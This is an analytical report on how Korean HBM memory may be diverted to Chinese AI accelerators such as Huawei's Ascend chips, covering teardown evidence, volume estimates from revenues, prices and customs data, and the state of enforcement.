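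The DRAM dies are the best evidence of who made the memory, since each company has its own circuit layouts and manufacturing processes. TechInsights identified the memory in Nvidia's B300 as twelve 24-gigabit dies made on Micron's D1β process. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) describes Samsung HBM3E that also has twelve 24-gigabit dies, made on Samsung's D1a process. Samsung's HBM2E has 16-gigabit dies, according to TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*. The part examined there came from an Intel server processor, so even an exact part number does not show which customer bought the memory.

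Published summaries can contain mistakes. For example, the summary for Samsung's HBM3E gives the stack's capacity as 32 GB, but twelve 24-gigabit dies hold 288 gigabits, or 36 GB.

Laboratories also have a reference for Chinese memory. TechInsights' *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis* covers the structure and materials of an ordinary DRAM die from CXMT. An HBM die would have a different layout, but its memory cells should resemble those in the ordinary die if CXMT made both with the same process.

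The date of manufacture is harder to establish. Most Micron components are marked with the year and week of manufacture and the die revision, but a bare HBM stack may not carry the same information. Any year etched into the die normally refers to the design, which a factory may keep producing for years. The die revision therefore shows only the earliest date the memory could have been made, and memory with an old revision may be recent.

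### The memory in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received a Huawei 910C and given its first analyses to subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October. TechInsights had examined "multiple samples" and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. It found Samsung HBM2E in one sample and SK Hynix HBM2E in another. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory. It did not report how many samples TechInsights examined, where TechInsights got them or when the Korean companies made the memory.

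SK Hynix said it had stopped all dealings with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with the entities named in US export rules. Huawei did not respond during a week-long Chinese holiday. Neither Korean company's statement rules out resale by other Chinese companies, the route that Patel and colleagues describe for Samsung's stockpiled stacks.

TSMC said that the logic dies appeared to match those TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. It also said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. *TechInsights Teardown*, a SemiWiki thread started by KevinK, mixes up these dates. Its title dates the dies to 2020, and a summary further down says TSMC made them in October 2024.

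The logic dies are much stronger evidence of a breach than the memory. TSMC made them to a Huawei design after US rules barred it from doing so, so someone must have concealed the real customer. Bloomberg identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. The memory, HBM2E, is a standard product that Samsung and SK Hynix could lawfully sell to many Chinese companies until the end of 2024. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* calls both the dies and the memory "smuggled", but the teardown supports that word only for the dies.

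The stockpile is the more likely source of the memory. It was already in China, and CSIS had reported, according to TrendForce, that Huawei held enough HBM for more than a year of production. Diverted memory could have reached the samples, but it would have had little time. Stacks that CoAsia sold in the first quarter of 2025 would have had to be packaged in Taiwan, removed from those packages in China, repackaged and sold in a finished accelerator before late August.

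The finding also does not rule out that Huawei used diverted memory. The 2025 allegation against CoAsia and Faraday concerned Samsung HBM2E, the same type that TechInsights found. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will build more 910Cs with both the remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, and a teardown might not show which was used. Even stockpiled memory may have reached Huawei improperly, because US restrictions on supplying Huawei predate the HBM controls.

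Two samples also provide very little evidence about a product made in the hundreds of thousands. If one 910C in ten contained diverted memory, there would be an 81% chance that neither of two randomly chosen chips had any.

### Signs that would point to diversion

A laboratory could learn more about the memory's origin from its date of manufacture, its generation, and any signs that it was previously attached elsewhere. The table shows which origins each finding would fit.

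| Finding in a Chinese accelerator | Stockpile | Decoy package | Loose smuggled stacks | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean HBM2E, date unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example from an A100 |
| Korean HBM2E made after December 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, as most donors are older |
| Korean HBM3E, date unknown | Only in small numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example from an H200 |
| Korean HBM3E with traces of earlier attachment | Unlikely | Yes | No | Yes |

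A reliable manufacturing date after December 2024 would be the strongest evidence that the memory did not come from the stockpile built before the export controls. An exporter might still argue that a slow grade of HBM2E had qualified for License Exception HBM, but would then have to produce the records the exception requires. An earlier date would prove much less, because Samsung could have made a stack in November 2024 and sold it months later to a distributor in Taiwan, from which it reached China.

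Surface marks can be false, so an investigator should check any date against the memory maker's records. If the stack has a readable serial number, those records might also identify the first buyer, which microscopy cannot do.

Korean HBM3E would be almost as strong a sign of diversion and much easier to find, because a laboratory can identify it from the dies without needing a date. The stockpile is largely HBM2E. Some HBM3E was already on the market in 2024, so a single chip could contain a few legally bought stacks, but such purchases would not explain HBM3E in a product made in large numbers. Salvage from a legally imported H200 is harder to rule out, although selling the removed memory would still normally break US rules.

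HBM3E from an unidentified maker is no longer evidence of foreign supply, because CXMT now makes small quantities of it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production is possible in 2027. A benchmark that shows HBM3E speeds therefore cannot replace an examination of the dies.

Traces of earlier attachment are the only sign that bears directly on whether a memory stack was removed from another package. Prying a stack off its package could leave old resin or damaged contacts on the underside. Heat also thickens the layer where solder reacts with copper, so this layer might be thicker in a stack that has been heated more than its neighbours. TechInsights already studies bonding materials and resin chemistry in its cross-sections, so a laboratory would not need new equipment to look for these signs.

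A workshop has to clean the contacts before the stack can be reused, so it is uncertain how many of the traces would survive. The traces could also have an innocent cause, since Huawei's reported packaging losses give it a reason to recover memory from its own rejects. To tell whether a stack came from a decoy or a dismantled Nvidia accelerator, analysts would have to match the old resin to a sample from a known package.

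Traces on one stack would therefore be weak evidence of diversion. They would be very strong evidence if the stack were Korean HBM3E made in 2026, because neither the stockpile nor Huawei's old rejects could explain traces on such a stack.

### The Ascend 950 and other chips of 2026

Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR on 20 March 2026 together with the Atlas 350, an accelerator card built around it, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. No public teardown appears to have identified the maker of the chip's memory. TechInsights' subscribers may know more, since they received the 910C analyses more than a month before the findings became public. Accelerators are also harder to obtain than phones, because most of them go straight into data centres. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* mentions an analysis of Huawei's Kirin 9030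 phone chip that confirmed which Chinese process had produced it.

Analysts disagree about whether the 950PR contains HBM. Huawei says it does and calls the memory its own, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company had not disclosed how the memory was made when it presented the chip in 2025. The Atlas 350 has 112 GB of this memory, called "HiBL 1.0". Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM.

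*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports speed tests on a 950PR and describes its memory as 128 GiB of HBM. It says that versions of the 950 differ in HBM stack height and that Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker compute dies. Huawei's monitoring software also lists the memory under "HBM", but that is only Huawei's label, and speed tests cannot identify who made a die or how it is attached.

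Epoch AI's reading is more convincing. The 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the 910C, which uses much older HBM2E. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 units in 2026. It probably could not have found enough HBM for all of them, since Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. A single cross-section of the memory could settle the question, because ordinary LPDDR lacks HBM's base die and vertical connections. If Epoch AI is right, the 950PR cannot contain diverted HBM.

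The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, would be a much better chip to examine. Huawei specifies up to 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. With four stacks, each would provide 1 TB/s, which is above HBM3's standard rate and more than twice HBM2E's. The stockpiled memory does not match these specifications, so finding Samsung or SK Hynix memory in the chip would point strongly to diversion. The laboratory would have to examine the DRAM dies, because a Huawei label on the stack would not reveal who made them.

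Huawei's own planned memory should be easy to recognise if it reaches a product. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current chips, which would show in the spacing of the contacts.

A fairly small sample of 950DTs could test one estimate of the smuggling. Epoch AI's median figures for 2026 are 240,000 units with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. If those figures are correct, one in four units has smuggled memory, and ten chips picked at random would include at least one of them 94% of the time. The chips would have to come from several buyers. Stan reported that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, so ten chips from one data centre might all contain memory from the same dealer.

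The same tests would work on accelerators from Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, which also appear to lack public teardowns that identify their memory. HBM2E in one of these chips would be as ambiguous as it is in the 910C. Korean HBM3E would again be the finding to look for, and it would show that demand for diverted memory extends beyond Huawei and its customers.

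## Estimates of volume from revenues, prices and trade records

Nobody has published a count of the HBM stacks smuggled into China, and The Information's sources gave no shipment figures. Analysts have had to estimate the volume from the memory China bought before the controls, the revenues of suspected middlemen, black-market prices and customs statistics.

### The stockpile and what it leaves unexplained

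Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the last month before compliance. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or were shipped by other means. AI Frontiers gives the same total but divides it into the same 7 million and another 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already bought from Samsung. The two totals probably share a source, so their agreement adds little support for the figure.

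The last month's purchases, which AI Frontiers values at more than $1 billion, should be the easiest to check because the sales were legal and nobody had a reason to hide them from customs. South Korea's memory exports to mainland China and Hong Kong should have risen by about that much around December 2024. If they did not, the stockpile was smaller than analysts believe, and more of the Korean memory in later Chinese accelerators would need another explanation.

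A stockpile of 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each, if no package failed. Apart from any small shipments under a licence or exception, HBM in Chinese accelerators must come from this stockpile, Chinese factories or diversion, including salvage. An analyst who knew how many accelerators with HBM China had built could subtract the stockpile and domestic production, and treat the remainder as diverted.

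The remainder is small compared with the uncertainty in the other figures. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei produced about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together hold 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make these chips. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

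If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile, it would have enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, or 410,000 if it had received 90%. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, which would leave none for 2026.

Estimates of Chinese production vary even more. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Five months later AI Frontiers put total Chinese output at 7 million. (It writes "dies", but its calculation of how many accelerators they would fill works only for stacks.) The difference of 5 million stacks is more than 15 times the amount of smuggled memory Epoch AI expects in Huawei's 2026 chips. Subtraction could therefore reveal a flow of several million stacks a year, but not one of a few hundred thousand.

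### Epoch AI's estimate of diverted memory

Epoch AI therefore estimates the diverted memory directly, in four steps:

1. It takes the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, the two Taiwanese companies in the 2025 allegation, and treats everything above a normal level as income from smuggled HBM.
2. It converts that income to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per GB.
3. It assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce.
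4. It allocates the memory to whichever Ascend chip could use it.

For 2026, the result is enough memory for about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put the smuggled memory into that year's 910Cs, which saved enough stockpiled memory to make about 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026. This raises its 2026 forecast for the chip from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and asks readers to treat it as a scenario.

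The 2025 result of 150,000 910Cs probably requires more memory than the revenue increase at either CoAsia or Faraday could account for alone. At 128 GB each, the chips hold 19.2 million GB. If that was 80% of the smuggled memory, the total was 24 million GB, which would have cost $360 million at $15 per GB. CoAsia's revenue jump in early 2025 was worth only about $230 million, and Faraday's revenue in the first three quarters was about $190 million above its late-2024 level. Together, the increases come to $420 million, enough for about 175,000 chips, or 140,000 if a fifth of the packages failed.

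Epoch AI therefore appears to have added the two companies' revenues together. But according to SemiAnalysis, CoAsia sold the memory to Faraday, so the same stacks would appear in both companies' revenue. Faraday's revenue would also include the logic dies and the packaging. Counting the memory once, using only CoAsia's revenue, gives about 96,000 chips, or 77,000 after packaging losses.

The assumed price may offset this error. AI Frontiers' value of $1 billion for 7 million stacks works out to about $143 a stack, or $9 per GB for the 16 GB stacks in the stockpile. At that price, CoAsia's $230 million would have bought 1.6 million stacks, and Huawei's share would have been enough for about 160,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI's figure of 150,000 could be about right even if its method is wrong.

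The smuggled memory may also partly overlap with the stockpile. Patel and colleagues mention the CoAsia and Faraday shipments just before they give their total of 13 million stacks "in sum", which includes other methods of shipment. Epoch AI treats all 13 million as purchases made before the controls and then adds the smuggled memory, so it counts the memory from CoAsia twice if the 13 million already includes it.

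Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E in both 2025 and 2026. The 910C was built for HBM2E and probably could not use them. The 2025 allegation concerned HBM2E, so the calculation for that year works better without the assumption. The 2026 calculation depends on it, because HBM2E would be useless in a 950DT.

The 2026 figure has weaker support than the one for 2025. Memory for 80,000 950DTs implies about $144 million in unusual revenue, but by early 2026 Faraday's sales had returned to normal, and higher memory prices could explain all of CoAsia's growth. The smuggler in The Information's investigation had his own design firm and may not have bought through CoAsia, so his trade could have grown or stopped without changing the revenues that Epoch AI used.

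### How the assumptions change the volume

Epoch AI bases its figure on the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which has four 24 GB stacks. The 80,000 chips would contain 320,000 stacks. At $15 per GB, each stack costs $360 and all 320,000 cost $115 million. If Huawei receives 80% of the smuggled memory, the whole trade comes to 400,000 stacks and $144 million.

The table keeps the $144 million fixed and varies the other assumptions. In the case with the heaviest losses, half the stacks survive removal from the decoy package and a quarter of the new accelerators then fail.

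| Case | Price per GB | Share going to Huawei | Stacks that end up in working chips | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15 | 80% | 100% | 80,000 |
| Cheaper memory | $9 | 80% | 100% | 133,000 |
| Price doubles | $30 | 80% | 100% | 40,000 |
| Shenzhen price of $4,000 a stack | $167 | 80% | 100% | 7,200 |
| More goes to other chip designers | $15 | 50% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Packaging losses only | $15 | 80% | 80% | 64,000 |
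| Removal and packaging losses | $15 | 80% | 37.5% | 30,000 |
| Price doubles, with both losses | $30 | 80% | 37.5% | 15,000 |

The assumed price has the largest effect on the volume estimate. Epoch AI calls $15 per GB "very conservative" when it values a hypothetical flow of smuggled memory in 2028. A low price is conservative there because it keeps the total cost down, but dividing a fixed revenue by a low price gives a larger volume. After the price rises of 2026, $15 is probably too low for a distributor's sales that year, so using it would overstate the number of chips sold.

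Losses matter because middlemen earn money on every stack they sell, including those that later break. At the highest loss rate in the table, Huawei's suppliers would need to start with about 850,000 stacks to yield 80,000 working 950DTs. If other Chinese buyers took another fifth of the trade, the total would be more than a million stacks.

The stacks could instead be the larger 36 GB kind, which would suit the 144 GB version of the 950DT. The same total capacity would then be enough for only 53,000 chips.

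### The $4,000 stack

A Shenzhen broker quoted The Information $4,000 for a stack of HBM3E, 11 times the $360 in Epoch AI's calculation, but the two prices apply at different points in the supply chain. CoAsia's revenue depends on what a distributor charges a design firm in Taiwan, while the broker's price includes the costs of packaging, smuggling and removal, plus several middlemen's profits. Dividing CoAsia's revenue by $4,000 would therefore be wrong, and the 7,200 chips in the table are better read as an extreme case than as a correction.

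At the broker's price, the 320,000 stacks in Epoch AI's estimate would cost $1.28 billion, which Huawei's customers could plausibly afford. The four stacks for one 950DT would cost $16,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews, gives a quoted price of more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the finished chip, so memory would make up about 43% of the selling price. That is a lot for one component but not absurd, since memory is normally about half of an AI chip's production cost. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, memory would make up 80% of the price, leaving little for anything else.

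The broker said that a stack had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier. If both prices are right, HBM3E became much scarcer in China within that year. Some of the increase is unrelated to export controls, because memory became more expensive everywhere. AI Frontiers reports that DRAM costs rose by about 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and prices continued to climb in 2026. Isolating the effect of the controls would require the price of the same stack outside China in the same month. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times as much as international buyers. This suggests that the controls, or the risks of evading them, account for much of the price, but the article gives no figures for individual products.

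At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540, so the earlier price of "several hundred dollars" in late 2025 was close to an ordinary price. Smuggled memory would probably have cost more if Chinese buyers had badly needed it, but they may not have. Huawei's main chip that year used HBM2E, which the stockpile still supplied, and the company had no accelerator in mass production that needed HBM3E. The later price increase could be partly due to the arrival of the 950DT, which does need the newer memory.

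A price as high as $4,000 a stack is compatible with either a tiny trade or a substantial one. More smuggling would normally push the price down, but unmet demand may be so large that even a few hundred thousand extra stacks would make little difference. Patel and colleagues estimated that in 2026 China could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs but would have enough HBM for only about 300,000.

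The figure also comes from a single broker. It is not known whether the price was for a 24 GB or a 36 GB stack, whether the stack was new or recovered from a package, or whether the seller guaranteed that it worked. The price for one unit could differ greatly from the price for a thousand. Quotes from several brokers for the same part over several months would be much more useful. For example, a sudden price rise after an arrest would suggest that the authorities had closed an important channel.

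### What mirror statistics can reveal

Researchers can use customs data to estimate smuggling without relying on anyone involved in it. Every international shipment should appear twice, as an export from one country and as an import into another, and mirror trade statistics compare the two records. If an exporter hides a shipment but the importer declares it correctly, the importing country will record more trade than the exporting country.

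Juniewicz applied this method to AI servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter in Malaysia who sends restricted Nvidia servers to China must hide them from anyone enforcing US rules and, since 2025, from Malaysian officials, who require a permit for US AI chips. The Chinese buyer breaks no US rule by declaring the goods accurately to Chinese customs, and may want proper import papers for tax or resale.

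Gaps can also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These effects are far too small to explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Resale through a third country is a more serious problem, because China normally records the country where goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore who resells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia.

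Revenue from China can far exceed recorded exports without any diversion, as in the case of chipmaking equipment. The three biggest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, much more than customs data on the origin of shipments would imply, according to KrASIA. The companies had moved production abroad, with Applied Materials and KLA both manufacturing in Singapore. An analyst who compared their Chinese revenue with US exports would find billions of dollars missing because the companies had shipped from other countries.

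Other evidence makes smuggling a credible explanation for the Malaysian gap. In separate work on smuggled accelerators, Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025. Smuggling on that scale could account for $3.2 billion over two years, although some of it would have gone through other countries.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used shipment records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found. Shipment records can show which companies were involved, which national totals can't, but they would give a very poor estimate of the volume.

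### HBM in customs records

No study appears to have used mirror statistics to look for diverted HBM. The method would probably miss the decoy route, because the exporter and importer would either describe the goods the same way or both leave them undeclared.

| Part of the journey | Exporter's record | Importer's record | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose stacks from South Korea to Taiwan | Memory | Memory | None |
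| Decoy packages from Taiwan or Southeast Asia to Hong Kong | Processors | Processors | None |
| Hand luggage from Hong Kong to the mainland | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Loose stacks sent to the mainland under a false export declaration | Other goods | Memory | Yes |

Only the last case resembles the trade in servers through Malaysia. It could occur when a foreign office or partner firm re-exports loose HBM and the buyer in China declares the memory correctly.

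Customs codes don't help identify the decoy packages either. The international system puts processors under 8542.31, even when combined with memory, and memory under 8542.32. A smuggler who declares a decoy package as a processor, as Stan describes, may therefore be using the correct customs code, whatever its status under US export law. Loose HBM falls under the memory code, together with ordinary DRAM and flash storage chips.

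According to TrendForce, Taiwan's International Trade Administration publishes exports only by four-digit heading, so one total covers both cheap laptops and Nvidia's most expensive AI servers. Processors and memory chips also share a heading, 8542, so a decoy package, a loose HBM stack and a phone processor would all count towards the same total.

A sudden rise in such a total can still suggest where to look for diversion. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. But buyers were also hurrying to get AI hardware before a new US rule took effect, and Malaysia was building its own data centres, so the increase alone did not show who would end up with the computers.

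Diverted HBM would be hard to detect in South Korea's exports to Taiwan because the legitimate trade is so large. If Nvidia produces the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and each carries eight stacks, Nvidia alone will need about 47 million stacks. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies 400,000 stacks, less than 1% of that, so ordinary changes in prices or delivery dates would easily hide them.

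Hong Kong's records might be slightly more useful. If couriers carry the packages over the border without declaring them, Hong Kong's processor imports should exceed its recorded exports and local use. But Hong Kong is one of the world's main trading centres for chips, and nobody measures its stocks and local consumption precisely enough to detect a surplus of a few hundred million dollars.

The declared value per processor could be a better clue than the total. A processor too weak for any data centre should be cheap, so a shipment of such processors at $2,000 each would look odd. This check requires records of individual shipments that give the model and price, and a smuggler could evade it by declaring a low value.

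Smugglers can also declare their goods as something else. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit and declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were bound for another destination in Asia. In October officials intercepted another shipment of servers, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipments had got through, Malaysia's trade records would have listed both under the wrong goods.

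Goods in hand luggage may leave no customs record. Tom's Hardware describes a South Korean company that bought controlled signal-conversion chips from official distributors and had some of them flown to China undeclared on 144 trips. The company hid its purchases by ordering more chips than its legitimate business needed. The undeclared chips would not have appeared in trade statistics, but the distributors' sales records showed how many chips the company had bought. A design firm that orders HBM for decoy processors would leave a similar record with its supplier.

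### What diverted memory adds to Huawei's output

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. On its figures, diverted memory supports 230,000 of them: the 80,000 950DTs, and the 150,000 910Cs made with stockpiled memory that Huawei saved in 2025. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical speed. A 950DT counts as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8, so the 230,000 chips would provide around 160,000 H100 equivalents, or 18% of Huawei's total for the year. If Huawei saved enough memory for only 77,000 910Cs, as the calculation from CoAsia's revenue suggests, the share drops to about 12%.

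This is a significant amount for Huawei but tiny compared with Nvidia's production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so even the higher estimate of Huawei's gain from diversion is 0.7% of that.

Patel and colleagues consider smuggling very important because they see HBM as the main limit on how many accelerators Huawei can make. In September 2025 they forecast that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. They also pointed out that China had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls in trade talks, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. A government would be expected to ask for what it needs most, so this is good evidence that memory was the tightest constraint.

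Huawei has since partly avoided the HBM limit with the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running large-scale AI services. HBM supply therefore no longer limits the total number of Ascend chips Huawei can make, but it still limits the number with high bandwidth. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of those in 2026, fewer than the million that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could not reach.

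Epoch AI also considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, but it doubts that smuggling could make Huawei competitive with Nvidia. In its hypothetical scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million, or about 11% of Nvidia's expected production that year.

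Epoch AI itself calls this flow implausibly large. It would amount to about 2.7 billion GB, or 13 times the memory in the entire stockpile, and would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. Couriers with suitcases could not carry anything close to that volume. Huawei would also need 11 times as many logic dies and enough packaging capacity to use them, so even 11% may be too high. If smuggling only matched Huawei's domestic supply, Huawei's output would double to about 2% of Nvidia's.

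Nvidia's lead over Huawei will depend less on memory supply in 2028 than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Each smuggled stack would therefore do less to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in 2028 than in 2026.

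The comparison with Nvidia matters less to a Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's chips than the number of Huawei accelerators it can buy. A few hundred thousand diverted memory stacks could mean tens of thousands more of those accelerators.

Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's figure of 11% compares theoretical computing speed, but memory bandwidth is often the limit when chips run a model to generate answers. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would equal 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, about three times their share by computing speed. If Huawei used the smuggled memory in the same kinds of chips, its total bandwidth in the tenfold case would reach about 35% of Nvidia's.

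## Investigations, prosecutions and proposed rule changes

Governments can demand purchase orders, shipping papers and bank records that outside analysts lack, but none is known to have used those powers in a public case over HBM. A search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no one charged, fined or blacklisted for diverting HBM. The search did not cover the case lists of BIS and the US Justice Department, or official records in Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong, so it could have missed a small case.

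The latest official summary of US enforcement, a joint statement of 16 November by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), doesn't mention memory either. It reports charges against 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. One of the six could involve HBM, since it is a semiconductor, but the only investigation the statement describes, that of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, concerns Nvidia's sales.

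### What exposed the accelerator cases

The public cases concern AI chips and the servers that contain them. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought an indictment over servers made by the American company Supermicro, and Taiwanese authorities carried out raids and arrests the same year. The Megaspeed case is useful for comparison because the US government has published a timeline.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed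 and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

| Case | Conduct at issue | Value | What exposed it | Last reported status | Would the same thing expose a decoy package? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Possible export violations involving Nvidia chips | Not stated | US monitoring, followed by a request for Nvidia's records | Criminal investigation open | Partly, through the memory maker's sales records |
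| Malaysia, June 2026 | 72 servers declared as computer components | 52.9 million ringgit | Customs | Goods seized | Unlikely, if the exporter declares a processor |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | Servers declared as electric components | $12.2 million | Customs | Shipment intercepted | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| TSMC, 2024 | Logic dies made for Huawei through an intermediary | Not stated | A TSMC die in a Huawei product | US order to stop exporting AI chips to China | Only if the memory is too new for the stockpile |

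Investigators could apply the first steps of the Megaspeed case to memory. The records of Samsung, SK Hynix and their distributors should show any obscure design firm that buys HBM3E. A visit to the firm would be less useful, because it has no reason to keep the finished packages and its owner could truthfully say that a customer in Hong Kong had bought them.

The two Malaysian seizures involved false descriptions of the goods, but an officer who opens a box of decoy packages declared as processors could find that the contents match the declaration.

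The TSMC case started with a logic die made to Huawei's design, which only Huawei could have been intended to use. HBM is a standard product, so the Korean HBM2E in the Ascend 910C was much weaker evidence. Korean HBM3E in large numbers of 950DTs or 960DTs would be much closer to the evidence that prompted the TSMC investigation.

### Why no HBM case has appeared

Investigations of this kind take years. The US government had been investigating Megaspeed for at least 22 months when it issued its statement, and still had no charges to announce. SemiAnalysis's article on CoAsia and Faraday was less than 20 months old in early December 2026, and The Information's report was five weeks old. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice wrote that they don't typically comment on open investigations, and made an exception because Megaspeed had attracted so much attention. An HBM investigation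 could therefore be under way without the public knowing.

Judging roughly by the number of accelerator cases, the lack of charges over diverted HBM is not very surprising. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the authorities have brought charges in no more than one investigation per $330 million of smuggled chips. CoAsia's unusual sales in early 2025 came to about $230 million, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies another $144 million. Even if all of that was diverted HBM, the same rate would have produced only about 1.1 investigations with charges, with a one-in-three chance of none.

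The real chance of seeing no cases is probably higher, because much accelerator smuggling never leads to charges and decoy packages are harder to recognise than servers. At that rate, a $1 billion trade would be expected to produce three investigations, and the chance of none would be only 5%. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence against a very large trade, and almost no evidence against one of the size analysts have estimated.

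Prosecutors may also doubt that they would win. Tom's Hardware headlined its article on The Information's investigation with the question "Is it smuggling if it's technically legal?" A criminal conviction under US export law requires proof of a wilful violation, and a defendant could point out that BIS has not defined the "dominant function" of a package. A prosecutor with limited time would do better to pursue a case involving a server that plainly needed a licence.

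The first HBM prosecution may therefore not involve the co-packaged exclusion. Prosecutors would have a simpler case against someone who sent loose stacks to China under a false description, or a design firm that lied to a memory maker about its customer, because charges over false statements don't require a court to decide what a decoy processor is for.

### The capacity of the Commerce Department

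The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice describe the government's record very favourably, citing the 17 defendants and monetary penalties across all export-control cases, which they put at 18 times the level under the Biden administration. One or two very large settlements could produce such an increase, so it is weak evidence of how many cases BIS can handle.

In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, anonymous insiders accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing investigators. According to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips almost came to a halt in 2025, and investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI. CBS News reports that Lutnick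 is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the Justice Department can charge smugglers while other cases stall at Commerce. The allegations concern Nvidia chips, but a blockage at Commerce would harm an HBM case even more. The FBI can follow couriers and read messages without much help from BIS, but it would need BIS to explain how the export rules classify a weak processor packaged with expensive memory.

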